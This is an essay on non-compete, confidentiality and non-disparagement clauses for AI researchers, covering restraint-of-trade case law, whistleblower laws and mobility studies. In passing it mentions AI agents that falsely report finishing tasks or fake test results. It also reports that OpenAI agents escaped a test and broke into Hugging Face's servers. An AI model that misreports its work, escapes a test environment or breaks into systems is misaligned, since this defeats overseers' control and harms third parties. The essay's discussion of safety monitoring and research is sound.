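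The public also loses the researcher's work. If 40 researchers each spend nine months on garden leave, together they lose 30 years of research time. Some of that time might have gone into better medicines or monitors that catch misbehaving AI agents. Even if the laboratories compensate all 40 researchers in full, the people who would have benefited from the research receive nothing, and they never agreed to the ban.

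## Can the public-interest part of the test take account of AI safety?

A restraint that is fair between an employer and a worker is still unenforceable if it harms the public, so a judge can consider its effects on people outside the contract. In principle, this includes everyone who would be safer if an AI researcher started a new job six months sooner. But judges seldom base a decision on harm to the public, and many of the clearest examples involve doctors.

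### What judges mean by harm to the public

When English judges discuss harm to the public interest, they often mean a loss of competition. In Credico v Lambert (2022), a dispute between marketing businesses, the Court of Appeal said that preventing competition between businesses is no more in the public interest than preventing competition from former employees, according to *Non Enforceability of Restraint of Trade Covenants between Unequal Commercial Entities*, a note by the barristers' chambers 3PB.

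The American Law Institute's comments on the Restatement (Second) of Contracts give a longer list of possible harms to the public. The public may lose the skills that a worker developed in the job. Ideas may spread more slowly, and people may be unable to move to the work where they would be most productive. The comments also mention a possible benefit, since an employer protected by a restraint may trust its staff with more confidential information and so work more efficiently.

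Public-interest arguments against a restraint usually fail because someone else can do the work. In Nordenfelt's case, Lord Macnaghten said that when a trade is open to everyone, it is hard to see how the public suffers if one person leaves it. He also dismissed the suggestion that Nordenfelt, who had received a fortune for his business, might end up living at public expense after having "committed industrial suicide". In a 1913 appeal from Australia about a coal cartel, Lord Parker said the judges knew of no restraint that was reasonable between the parties but unenforceable because it injured the public.

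Many harmful clauses are also too broad, and a judge can reject them for that reason without considering the public. Palantir's customers include hospitals and law enforcement agencies, so the public might have had some interest in where its engineers worked. But the US District Court for the Southern District of New York thought Palantir's non-compete was probably too broad, so it did not have to decide whether the clause would injure the public.

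Judges also see a public interest in making people keep their promises. In Nordenfelt's case, Lord Watson said in the House of Lords that the community suffers "far greater injury" from breaches of fair dealing than from restraints of trade.

English judges relied on harm to the public in *Wyatt v Kreglinger and Fernau* (1933), but their reasoning is hard to defend. A firm of wool merchants had promised a retiring employee £200 a year as long as he stayed out of the wool trade. It stopped paying after about nine years, and he sued. The Court of Appeal treated the condition as a restraint of trade, because paying someone not to compete discourages competition much as a promise not to compete does. He lost his pension, even though the rule was supposed to protect his freedom to work. Two of the judges also thought the arrangement deprived the country of a capable man's work, but more than two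 million people in Britain were unemployed that year, so the country can hardly have been short of workers.

### Doctors and lawyers

The argument is much stronger when the worker is hard to replace. In Davis v Mason (1793), a surgeon had promised not to practise within ten miles of Thetford. Lord Kenyon rejected the argument that the townspeople would suffer, because every other surgeon was free to practise there.

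In Iredell Digestive Disease Clinic v. Petrozza (1988), the North Carolina Court of Appeals refused an injunction to enforce a doctor's non-compete clause because of the possible harm to public health. Petrozza, a gastroenterologist, had promised not to practise within 20 miles of Statesville for three years after leaving the clinic. Enforcing the promise would have left the town with one gastroenterologist, and local doctors gave evidence that one was not enough.

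The Arizona Supreme Court went further in Valley Medical Specialists v. Farber (1999). Farber, a lung specialist, had promised not to practise within five miles of any of his old group's offices for three years. The court refused to enforce the promise, partly because it gave great weight to patients' freedom to keep seeing a doctor they trusted. On that reasoning, patients can be harmed even if another competent doctor is available.

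Some American states have since protected doctors by statute, and Sullivan cites laws in Connecticut and Indiana. Indiana's law gives a doctor the right to buy out of a non-compete at a reasonable price, which compensates the employer without taking the doctor away from patients.

American lawyers have stronger protection. Rule 5.6 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules, which states use as the basis for their own rules, forbids lawyers to offer or make an agreement that restricts a lawyer's right to practise after leaving a firm, except in agreements about retirement benefits. The ban applies even where clients have plenty of other lawyers to choose from. The official comment explains that such agreements limit clients' freedom to choose a lawyer.

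English law has no such general rule for solicitors. In Whittaker v Howe (1841), a solicitor sold his practice and promised not to practise in England or Scotland, but then set up nearby. Lord Langdale enforced the promise because he thought the public would not suffer much from the solicitor's absence. In Bridge v Deacons (1984), the Privy Council, which hears appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, upheld a five-year ban on a Hong Kong solicitor acting for his old firm's clients.

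AI researchers are more like Petrozza than like lawyers. People who use an AI model choose a product or a company, and few know who tested the model, so the law has no relationship of trust between researcher and client to protect. AI research also has no professional body that can discipline people for offering non-competes. A researcher would therefore have to argue that they are hard to replace.

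### The inventor of a ventilator

The English case most helpful to researchers concerned a mechanical ventilator invented by Zamir Hayek, a paediatrician. Maitland Chambers' *Dranez Anstalt & Ors v Zamir Hayek & Ors (2001)* recounts how investors put money into his family's companies in March 1994, after he and his brothers promised in a side letter not to compete. The promise had no fixed end date. Hayek stopped working for the companies a year later and set up his own ventilator business.

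The trial judge found that Hayek had taken no secrets and had used only knowledge and skill from his medical training and practice. The judge still held that the investors could enforce the promise. By then their companies' business had almost collapsed, so he awarded them damages instead of an injunction, which would have destroyed Hayek's successful business without helping theirs.

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on public policy grounds. According to the case note *Dranez Anstalt and Others v Hayek and Others* (2002), the court held that only a wholly exceptional case could justify restraining someone able to make a real contribution to science. Patent law already rewards invention with a monopoly, and the investors were trying to extend that monopoly by contract.

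If courts applied this to every gifted scientist, hardly any frontier researcher could be held to a non-compete, but they have not done so. A court barred Pellerey from joining Tesla even though he had done doctoral research on quieter motors. Hayek's promise also came from an investment, had no end date and concerned a patented invention. AI laboratories protect many of their methods as trade secrets, so the balance Parliament struck in patent law does not directly apply to those methods. A researcher could answer that secrecy strengthens her case, because patentees must at least publish their inventions.

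### The argument for a safety researcher

Nadia, an imagined researcher in London, builds monitors that detect when AI agents falsely report finishing a task. She resigns to do the same work at a rival, which plans to release an agent that will manage hospital prescriptions. Her six-month non-compete would bar her from starting there until after the release.

She can argue that patients in those hospitals are in the same position as Petrozza's patients. They have no say in her contract, but they may get worse care because of it. Her old laboratory would lose only a commercial advantage if she moved, and the law already allows for that by letting it protect its trade secrets.

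To succeed, she would need to show that few other people could do her work. If the rival already employs 30 people who can build such monitors, Lord Kenyon's answer applies to her too. Her case would be stronger if she were one of very few people who had made a monitor work on an agent of this size and the others were all under contract elsewhere. Being unusually good at her job would not be enough, because the question is what patients would lose if somebody else did it.

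The harm must also be specific. A judge can count the specialists left in Statesville and hear from doctors about emergencies, but Nadia would be asking the judge to compare two versions of a product that nobody has used yet. Suppose a serious failure would cost £400 million and her absence would raise the chance of one from 1% to 1.5%. Her absence would then add £2 million in expected harm, which might be more than her old laboratory would lose. But nobody can measure such a small difference in risk, and there would be no difference if another engineer would have found the same faults.

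Her old laboratory can also argue that an AI company can wait six months to release a product, whereas Petrozza's clinic could not argue that a patient with internal bleeding can wait three years for a doctor. If the rival releases its agent without adequate monitoring, the danger comes largely from its own decision. Nadia could correctly reply that the patients will be hurt whoever is to blame, but a court would be reluctant to let a company escape a competitor's contract by threatening to be careless.

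The judge would also want to know whether the new job really concerns safety. A monitor that stops an agent from cheating makes the agent safer, but it also makes the agent easier to sell and may allow the rival to release it sooner. Her job title would be poor evidence, because the rival could rename a training job "safety research" without changing the work. A written description of her duties would be better, together with a promise from the rival that she will not help to train its models during the six months.

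Timing is a further difficulty, because English judges assess whether a clause is reasonable as of the date of the agreement. Lord Macnaghten approved an earlier judge's remark that courts need not look for "improbable and extravagant contingencies" to make a reasonable contract void. If Nadia signed three years ago, before the rival planned to sell anything to hospitals, this release may not make her clause unenforceable. She would have to show that the laboratory could have foreseen, when she signed, that keeping people like her away from competitors would endanger the public.

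An injunction, however, depends on the facts at the time the judge rules on it. Even if the clause is valid, Nadia could ask the judge to refuse an injunction and leave the laboratory to claim damages. The trial judge did this with Hayek's investors, though for a different reason. If her judge agreed, Nadia could start work before the release, and the laboratory would be paid for any loss it could prove. This seems a better way to protect patients than striking down the clause. It would also leave the clause in force for people whose work has nothing to do with safety.

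### Can public danger rescue a clause that is too wide?

Conversely, laboratories may want to use the public interest to justify a wider restraint. Ruth's cheap method of training a model to break into computer networks might need only six months' protection as a trade secret. Suppose her laboratory nevertheless made her promise not to work for any AI company for three years, and argued that the longer and wider ban was reasonable because the public would be in danger if the method spread.

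The argument against the laboratory has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An employer must justify a restraint by a legitimate interest of its own.
2. Harm to the public is a reason for a court to refuse to enforce a restraint.
3. Therefore, the danger of spreading hazardous know-how cannot rescue a clause that is wider than the employer needs.

The laboratory could challenge the first premise by citing Heydon (1975), who wrote in *Recent Developments in Restraint of Trade* that a restraint needs a legitimate interest "of the person who imposes the restraint, or of the public". Read literally, this would let Ruth's laboratory rely on the public's interest alone. But Heydon was summarising a doctrine that also covers sports leagues and petrol stations. In the cases about former employees, from Mason to Tillman, the judges asked what the employer needed.

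A case reported in Estates Gazette gives some support for counting other people's interests along with the employer's. The court accepted that doctors could reasonably want to keep a pharmacy at their medical centre, in their own interests and those of their patients. However, the doctors had a professional interest in the pharmacy, and their patients' needs helped to explain that interest. A laboratory could use the case to support the claim that safety is part of its own purpose, but it would still have to show that a three-year ban was necessary to protect its own interest.

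Nordenfelt's case is a better challenge to the second premise, because the judges treated the danger his products posed to the public as a reason to enforce the restraint. Lord Macnaghten thought that stopping someone from making weapons abroad could hardly injure the British public. Lord Watson doubted that it had ever been English policy to encourage competition in selling arms to the country's potential enemies.

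But the judges considered danger only in answering an objection. They had already found that the ban was no wider than the buyer needed, and were deciding whether it should still fail because it hurt the public. Ruth's laboratory could use danger in the same way. If its ban were limited to six months and to closely related work, and Ruth argued that the public would lose her research, the laboratory could reply that the public would be better off if she kept away from that work for a while.

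A ban that is wider than the laboratory needs fails before a court considers the public interest. In New York, a clause must satisfy each part of the three-part test, so a benefit to the public cannot save a clause that is too wide. Under the Restatement, a restraint greater than the employer needs is also unreasonable, whatever its effect on the public.

Courts consider the public interest again when they decide whether to grant the laboratory an injunction. In New York's federal courts, a preliminary injunction must serve the public interest, and one that prevented cyberattacks plainly would. But this is an extra requirement, and meeting it doesn't make the clause enforceable. Lord Macnaghten said that a court would have "erred grievously" if it had used an injunction to enforce a promise void at common law.

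An English judge also could not use the injunction to create a more sensible ban. In J A Mont v Mills (1992), an executive had promised not to join another company in the tissue-paper industry for a year. The Independent reported that the Court of Appeal refused, as a matter of policy, to enforce a narrower version of a clause that was manifestly too wide. So a judge could not turn Ruth's three-year ban into an order to stay away from companies likely to misuse her method. A New York judge could narrow the clause in a suitable case, but only to what the laboratory legitimately needed.

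The reply is stronger at the start of a case, when the judge does not yet know whether the clause is valid. A credible danger to the public might then persuade an English judge to keep Ruth out of the new job for a few weeks. That could be sensible if the danger is grave, although a few weeks may be a large part of a short ban.

So the conclusion holds for a final decision, and there are good reasons to want it to. If a laboratory could justify any ban by pointing to danger, it would be deciding for itself which of its competitors the public should fear. It can instead ask for an order forbidding Ruth to disclose or use the method anywhere, which is better suited to the risk. Such an order would apply even at a company that did not compete with the laboratory, and it would not stop her from doing other research. If the order is not enough to contain the method, public rules are a better answer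 than a wider employment contract.

### What would the judge know?

Even where the law allows a judge to consider safety, the evidence may be poor because each side has reasons to leave out what the judge most needs to know. To prove that patients need Nadia, the rival would have to admit that its agent is unsafe without her. Hospitals might then cancel their orders, and anyone the agent later harmed could quote the admission in court. The rival would prefer to say that its agent is already safe and that Nadia would make it even better, but that would defeat her argument that the public needs her.

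Her old laboratory would argue that plenty of other people can build monitors. In a case like Ruth's, it would argue that her method is exceptionally dangerous, but it would not want to explain the method to a competitor's lawyers. Courts can manage this difficulty by restricting who sees confidential evidence. It is harder to find a witness who understands the method and has no stake in the result, because many of those who understand it work for one of the laboratories.

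Probably no one would represent the patients. In Petrozza's case, local doctors could speak for them from experience. Here a judge could seek evidence from a hospital or an independent testing body. American federal judges can appoint their own experts, and English judges can direct the two sides to share one expert. Getting this evidence takes time, and employers usually want an injunction quickly. Palantir waited about three months for its hearing, which would have used up nearly half of a six-month ban.

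Judges can still handle technical evidence, as they regularly do in patent cases. A judge could find out how many people are able to do Nadia's job, what she would be doing each day, and whether the rival would delay its release. Those questions are similar to the ones about doctors in Statesville. It would be harder to estimate the chance that a training method will lead to a disaster years later, and two companies with opposite commercial interests are unlikely to help much.

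Lord Watson's speech suggests how a judge could avoid making that estimate alone. He said that English courts have no power to "mould and stereotype national policy", but must find out what the country's policy is at the time and refuse to enforce contracts that violate it. The Court of Appeal did something similar for Hayek when it relied on the balance in patent law and did not have to decide how much the world needed better ventilators. If Parliament had said that certain safety work must not be delayed, Nadia could rely on that and would have much less to prove about her own importance.

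She would have less chance of raising any of this in public if her case went to arbitration, as Palantir's did, because hospitals and patients might never learn of the case.

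## Can a researcher bound by contract still share safety findings and warnings?

Nadia, the London researcher who builds monitors for AI agents, can make other companies' AI safer without changing jobs. Suppose she finds that a common type of monitor fails to detect when agents fake their test results. She could publish the finding, or explain it privately to engineers at another laboratory or to an evaluator (an organisation that tests AI models independently). If her employer ignored the problem and prepared to sell an agent with a faulty monitor, she could warn a regulator or the public.

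A researcher's non-compete clause does not prohibit her from sharing safety findings and warnings, because it restricts only where she works and what business she starts. Other terms in her contract and company rules could stop her.

| What Nadia might do | What could stop her |
|---|---|
| Publish the finding | The confidentiality agreement and the laboratory's rules for approving papers |
| Explain it to another laboratory or an evaluator | The confidentiality agreement and the laboratory's rules on outside contacts |
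| Warn a regulator or the public | The confidentiality agreement and, if she criticises the laboratory, a non-disparagement clause (a promise not to criticise the company) |

A non-compete can still discourage a warning indirectly, because it makes it harder to find another job after losing one. If the laboratory dismissed Nadia for speaking out but gave her full notice and pay, she might still have to wait six months before doing similar work elsewhere.

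### Papers that wait or never appear

A laboratory doesn't need a special clause to control publication, since unpublished research is usually confidential until the employer releases it. In April 2025 the Financial Times, relying on seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the company had made publishing harder, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). DeepMind placed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers on generative AI, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher could not imagine DeepMind now publishing Google's 2017 papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

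Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers also said DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Delaying a paper about a weakness can be justified while the model's developer fixes it. That reason doesn't apply to a paper showing only that a product is worse than its competitors, which customers and regulators would want to know.

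Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish research about the risks of highly capable AI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say over what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

### Promises not to criticise the company

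Kokotajlo had also refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement when he left OpenAI, which put at risk nearly $2 million of shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). In June 2024 he was one of 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories complained that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns".

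The issue came up again at DeepMind in October 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned over Google's military contracts, as Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. She told the BBC that her contract in principle barred her from criticising Google for life, and that she had decided to ignore it. Other British employees then checked their contracts and found similar clauses, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026). Dozens joined an internal discussion, where some compared the clause to George Orwell's *1984*.

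The Washington Post reported the protest on 3 November, after reading one contract and interviewing two current employees. Google replied that it does not enforce the restriction against former employees and has removed it from new hires' contracts, according to International Business Times' *Google AI Researchers Want Google to Remove Contract Clauses* (2026). A spokesperson said "we’ve always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility", and Google pointed to its internal channels for raising concerns. The protesters want Google to change existing contracts too, which it has not done. One employee told the Post that if the clause is unenforceable, "the reason is to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*).

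Google's answer is weaker than a change to the contracts, because a new executive could reverse a policy of not enforcing the clause. A former employee deciding whether to give an interview would have to trust that this won't happen. If Google does not intend to use the clause, it would lose nothing by deleting it. The change for new hires is also narrow, since Google removed only the part that continued after the job ended.

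Even if the protesters win, they will still be bound by their confidentiality agreements. Liguori could explain her objection to military work using public facts, so a non-disparagement clause was the main contractual obstacle. Nadia's warning would depend on unpublished test results, which she still could not reveal if the non-disparagement clause were deleted.

Researchers in the United States seem to criticise their employers more freely. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes company policies that let top researchers say much of what they like on X, and attributes their influence to how hard they are to replace. When Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, several colleagues still at the company endorsed his concerns. A junior employee who is easy to replace can't count on the same tolerance.

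### The dismissals at OpenAI

Sharing technical information privately is riskier for a researcher than giving an opinion in public, because the rules are often unclear. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped from a test and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to investigate. On 1 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with three members of its safety staff. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation, Mikita Balesni had also worked on it, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager.

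OpenAI said the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. On 9 October it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

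Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their account in posts on X and in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he told his managers what he was doing and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

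Wang said OpenAI gave a different reason in her case, that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, she had received the access for recruiting, and when she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove it, but it didn't. She said she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking to the press.

Outsiders can't tell which side is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence and the researchers have their reputations to defend. A laboratory has a legitimate reason to control what it gives an evaluator, since details of how it monitors its agents could help someone evade the monitoring. But Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation. If that is true, even a careful employee could have had trouble knowing what was allowed, and future employees may tell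 evaluators too little.

The letter asks OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Clear rules would protect both the company's secrets and the employees who follow them, whichever account is correct. At the end of October, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to protect whistleblowers, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

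### Confidentiality agreements that work like non-competes

The confidentiality agreement appears in every row of the table above, and it usually lasts longest. Hrdy and Seaman (2024), in *Beyond Trade Secrecy*, studied agreements that came to light in US federal trade secret lawsuits. Many covered far more than trade secrets, including public information and workers' general skill and knowledge. They prohibited using the information as well as disclosing it. Nearly half provided for paying legal fees and costs, and almost none had an end date.

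In Brown v. TGS Management (2020), a California appeal court refused to enforce a securities trader's confidentiality promise because it had the effect of a non-compete. He had promised to keep secret all information "used or usable in" trading securities, or relating to it. Read literally, the promise would have kept him from trading for the rest of his life.

These agreements all came from lawsuits, so they may not be typical, and the study did not focus on AI laboratories. If Ruth had signed a similar clause, promising never to use "any information relating to the training of language models", she could join a rival in October but might break her contract on her first day. Under such a clause, Nadia could not safely tell another laboratory that a certain warning sign is useless, even if most people in the field already suspected it.

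American courts usually enforce confidentiality agreements without the scrutiny they give non-competes. Hrdy and Seaman propose that an agreement that goes beyond trade secrets should be unenforceable unless the employer proves that it is reasonably related to protecting information that is actually secret and that it does not work like a non-compete.

Employers can object that a confidentiality agreement is milder than a non-compete because it lets people take any job they like. If employers can't rely on confidentiality agreements, they may ask for more non-competes. Courts might also have to examine thousands of ordinary agreements that cause no trouble.

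That is a good reason to leave narrow agreements alone, but not to enforce one that covers nearly everything a researcher knows. Courts should apply the reasonableness test to what the agreement covers, because a worker gains little from being free to take a job if she may not use her skill in it. The test should treat duration differently for confidentiality agreements. A non-compete keeps someone out of work, so each extra month needs a justification, whereas a promise to keep one training recipe secret restricts Ruth little even after ten years. For confidentiality, it makes more sense to ask whether the information is still secret than to set a fixed number of months.

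This reform would free Nadia to use her general knowledge, but not to publish her new finding. The finding is specific and unpublished, so a reasonable confidentiality agreement could cover it. She could reveal it without permission only if a law overrode the contract.

### What whistleblowing law protects

UK law gives Nadia fairly broad protection. Under the Employment Rights Act 1996, a contract term is void if it would prevent a worker from making a protected disclosure. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or harm, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to someone's health or safety, even if the danger is legal. The protection can continue after the job ends, but it doesn't cover all public criticism, as Radar Digital notes. Nadia would probably be protected if she disclosed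 evidence that her employer was about to sell hospitals a dangerous agent, but she might not be if she made a general objection to military contracts.

The conditions also depend on whom she tells. They are lightest if she tells her employer or a lawyer, and a little stricter if she tells a regulator on an official list. Britain has no dedicated AI regulator, so it may be unclear which body to approach. To go to a newspaper, she must normally believe the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must either have raised the matter already or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Going public must also be reasonable in the circumstances. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious matters.

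English judges can also refuse to protect a confidence if the public interest in disclosure is strong enough. In Lion Laboratories v Evans (1984), two former employees of a breathalyser manufacturer gave the press internal documents that cast doubt on the device's accuracy. The Court of Appeal allowed a newspaper to use them because faulty readings could lead to wrongful convictions, even though the company had not necessarily done anything wrong. An AI researcher with evidence of a faulty safety test could make a similar argument, but would have to risk a lawsuit to find out whether it worked.

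California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits frontier AI developers from using contracts or policies to stop certain employees from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel.

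SB 53's whistleblower protection is narrow. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments reduced the number of people it covers. The final law protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who discovers a danger while working on something else may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also does not specifically protect going to the press. A fault that might injure ten patients is too small to count as a catastrophic risk under the law.

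The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and the AI Act extends it to breaches of that Act. The Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so employees can report a company that fails to do so. They can go directly to the authorities, or to the public if the authorities don't act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public interest. But the directive doesn't cover dangers that break no EU rule, and DeepMind's London staff generally can't rely on it because the UK has left the EU.

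The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Sayidali and colleagues point out that ordinary whistleblower laws gave little protection to the people who signed the 2024 letter, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal. The Defend Trade Secrets Act has the same gap, since it lets someone reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also cover a company's failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. In October 2026 the National Whistleblower Center, an American advocacy group, was still campaigning for Congress to pass it.

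State officials can make reporting easier in the meantime. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a secure portal, anonymously if they wished, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). Anonymity offers less protection when few people knew about the problem. Even a worker with full legal protection may struggle to prove why she lost her job. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company gave an unrelated reason, which she denies.

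These laws all cover reports of danger or wrongdoing, and none gives Nadia a general right to show a competitor how to build a better monitor. If she did so without permission, she would be revealing a trade secret to a company that can profit from it, and whistleblowing law would be very unlikely to protect her, even if the monitor might save many patients.

Laboratories can permit their researchers to share safety findings. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. Such agreements cover what the companies choose to share, so they are least likely to include a monitor that helps one company sell its agents. If Nadia's employer keeps the monitor to itself, a rival would have to hire her to benefit from her general skill at building monitors, and her non-compete would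 then apply.

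## Do non-competes slow the spread of knowledge?

Non-compete clauses should slow the spread of knowledge if companies can get much of what researchers like Nadia know only by hiring them. Economists have tested this mainly in the United States, where each state decides how readily its courts enforce non-competes. The debate began with an attempt to explain why California did so well without enforcing them.

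### Silicon Valley and Route 128

In the mid-1970s, the American electronics industry had two main centres. Silicon Valley led in semiconductors, and the area along Route 128, a ring road around Boston, led in minicomputers. During the 1980s Silicon Valley pulled far ahead. In 1994 AnnaLee Saxenian, a scholar of regional economies, gave a mostly cultural explanation. Engineers in Silicon Valley changed jobs often, founded companies and exchanged ideas with people at other firms, so a solution found at one company soon reached the rest. The large companies on Route 128 did more of their work in-house and expected their engineers to stay.

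In 1999 the law professor Ronald Gilson argued that the difference in culture came from the law, because Massachusetts enforced reasonable non-competes and California did not. He saw a collective action problem like the one that British technology founders described in their open letter. Each company gains by keeping its own staff, but if all do this, each loses the people and ideas it would have gained from the others. California's law stopped all of them from using non-competes to keep staff. Gilson warned that this explanation might not apply to other places or industries.

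Many people have since used it with less caution. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority told the government in its *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2026) that California's ban appeared to be a significant factor in Silicon Valley's success. In *Proposed Brief of Amici Curiae Professors* (2024), a court brief supporting a federal ban, Lemley and Malone compared California with Washington state, which enforces non-competes. Former Google employees had founded about 114 start-ups for each year of the company's existence, compared with 75 for Microsoft and 49 for Amazon, both based in Washington. But these figures don't account for how many people each company employed, or for how much easier it is to raise money near Google's headquarters.

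The law professors Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman (2020) think the story about Silicon Valley is mostly wrong. California's ban on non-competes was less complete during the Valley's rise than people now assume. Federal courts there sometimes enforced narrow non-competes until the state's supreme court ruled this out in 2008. Companies also had other ways to keep staff or restrict their moves, such as patent and trade secret lawsuits, and shares that staff lost if they left early. The engineer Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project and ended up at Uber. A judge then barred him from working on the disputed technology and Uber later fired him, which was close to what a non-compete would have achieved.

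Boston's engineers were also more mobile than this story implies. Barnett and Sichelman cite a study of 22 Massachusetts computer firms between 1965 and 1975, in which half the products came directly from technology that people had worked on at previous employers. They think Route 128 fell behind because its companies had committed to minicomputers just before the personal computer made them obsolete. They also point out that Boston recovered. In 2015, biotechnology firms in New England raised about $10.6 billion from outside investors, compared with $6.5 billion in the San Francisco Bay Area.

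Given these objections, the comparison can't prove Gilson's theory, but the theory could still be true. Non-competes could have slowed Boston down even if the personal computer did more damage.

### Michigan's accidental experiment

Economists look for a state that changed its law so they can separate the effect of non-competes from everything else that differs between two states. Unplanned changes are best, because a legislature that changes the law deliberately may be responding to something, such as a wave of resignations, that would itself affect how often people change jobs.

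Michigan seems to have made non-competes enforceable by accident. It had refused to enforce them since 1905, but in March 1985 a general reform of competition law repealed the old statute. More than twenty pages of official analysis of the reform do not mention non-competes as a reason for it, and a local employment lawyer recalled that the change came "really out of the blue".

*Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment* (Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, 2008; published in a journal in 2009) used patents to measure how often inventors changed jobs. A patent names its inventors and usually the company they work for, so an inventor whose next patent belongs to a different company has probably changed jobs. The study followed 98,468 inventors who had patented before the reform, either in Michigan or in one of ten other states that it classed as not enforcing non-competes. The published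 version gives the raw figures for how often they moved.

| | Before the reform | After the reform | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 7.18% | 8.98% | 1.80 points |
| The other states | 7.95% | 10.80% | 2.85 points |

Inventors in Michigan moved more after non-competes became enforceable, but the increase was smaller than in the other states, where the rate rose by 2.85 points. If Michigan's rate had risen by the same amount without the reform, it would have reached about 10%, so the reform appears to have lowered it by about one point. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It accounts for anything that was always different about Michigan and anything that affected all the states equally, but it can still mislead if something else happened only in Michigan at about the same time.

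Michigan's car industry had several bad years in the early 1980s, which could also have affected how often inventors changed jobs. After allowing for that and other differences between inventors, Marx and colleagues estimated that the reform reduced job changes by 19.8% among inventors outside car companies. The effect was larger for specialists. A general programmer can find work at many companies that don't compete with their last employer, but an expert in speech recognition, like a frontier AI researcher, mostly can't.

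*Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that after Michigan's reform, technical workers there became more likely to switch industry than similar workers elsewhere, and that those who switched earned less. This suggests that non-competes can waste knowledge as well as slow its spread, because some people move to jobs where they can't use what they know.

Barnett and Sichelman have two main objections to the Michigan study. The first is that most of the comparison states did enforce reasonable non-competes, whatever their statutes appeared to say. This is the weaker objection, because the method mainly requires states whose law did not change. The second is that the effect should have started small and grown, because the reform did not revive clauses signed before 1985 and so at first bound only people who signed new ones. Marx and colleagues instead found that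 the effect was strongest in the early years. Unless inventors were obeying clauses that no court would enforce, something else may explain part of the result. Barnett and Sichelman also calculate that the whole effect amounts to only 100 to 200 job changes a year within Michigan, so a modest error could matter.

### Hawaii's ban for technology workers

Hawaii changed its law in the opposite direction. From July 2015 it banned new non-competes for employees of technology businesses, defined as those that earn most of their income from developing software or information technology. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) compared these workers with people in other Hawaiian industries and with technology workers in other states. It then combined the two comparisons to control for both a boom in Hawaii and a boom in software.

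Hawaii's ban on non-competes increased job mobility by 11% and the pay of newly hired technology workers by about 4%. Average pay for all technology workers rose by only 0.7%, which makes sense because the ban did not apply to existing contracts. But that exemption makes the rise in mobility harder to explain, since many workers must still have been bound by old clauses. Hawaii is also a small state with few technology companies, so the results may not apply elsewhere.

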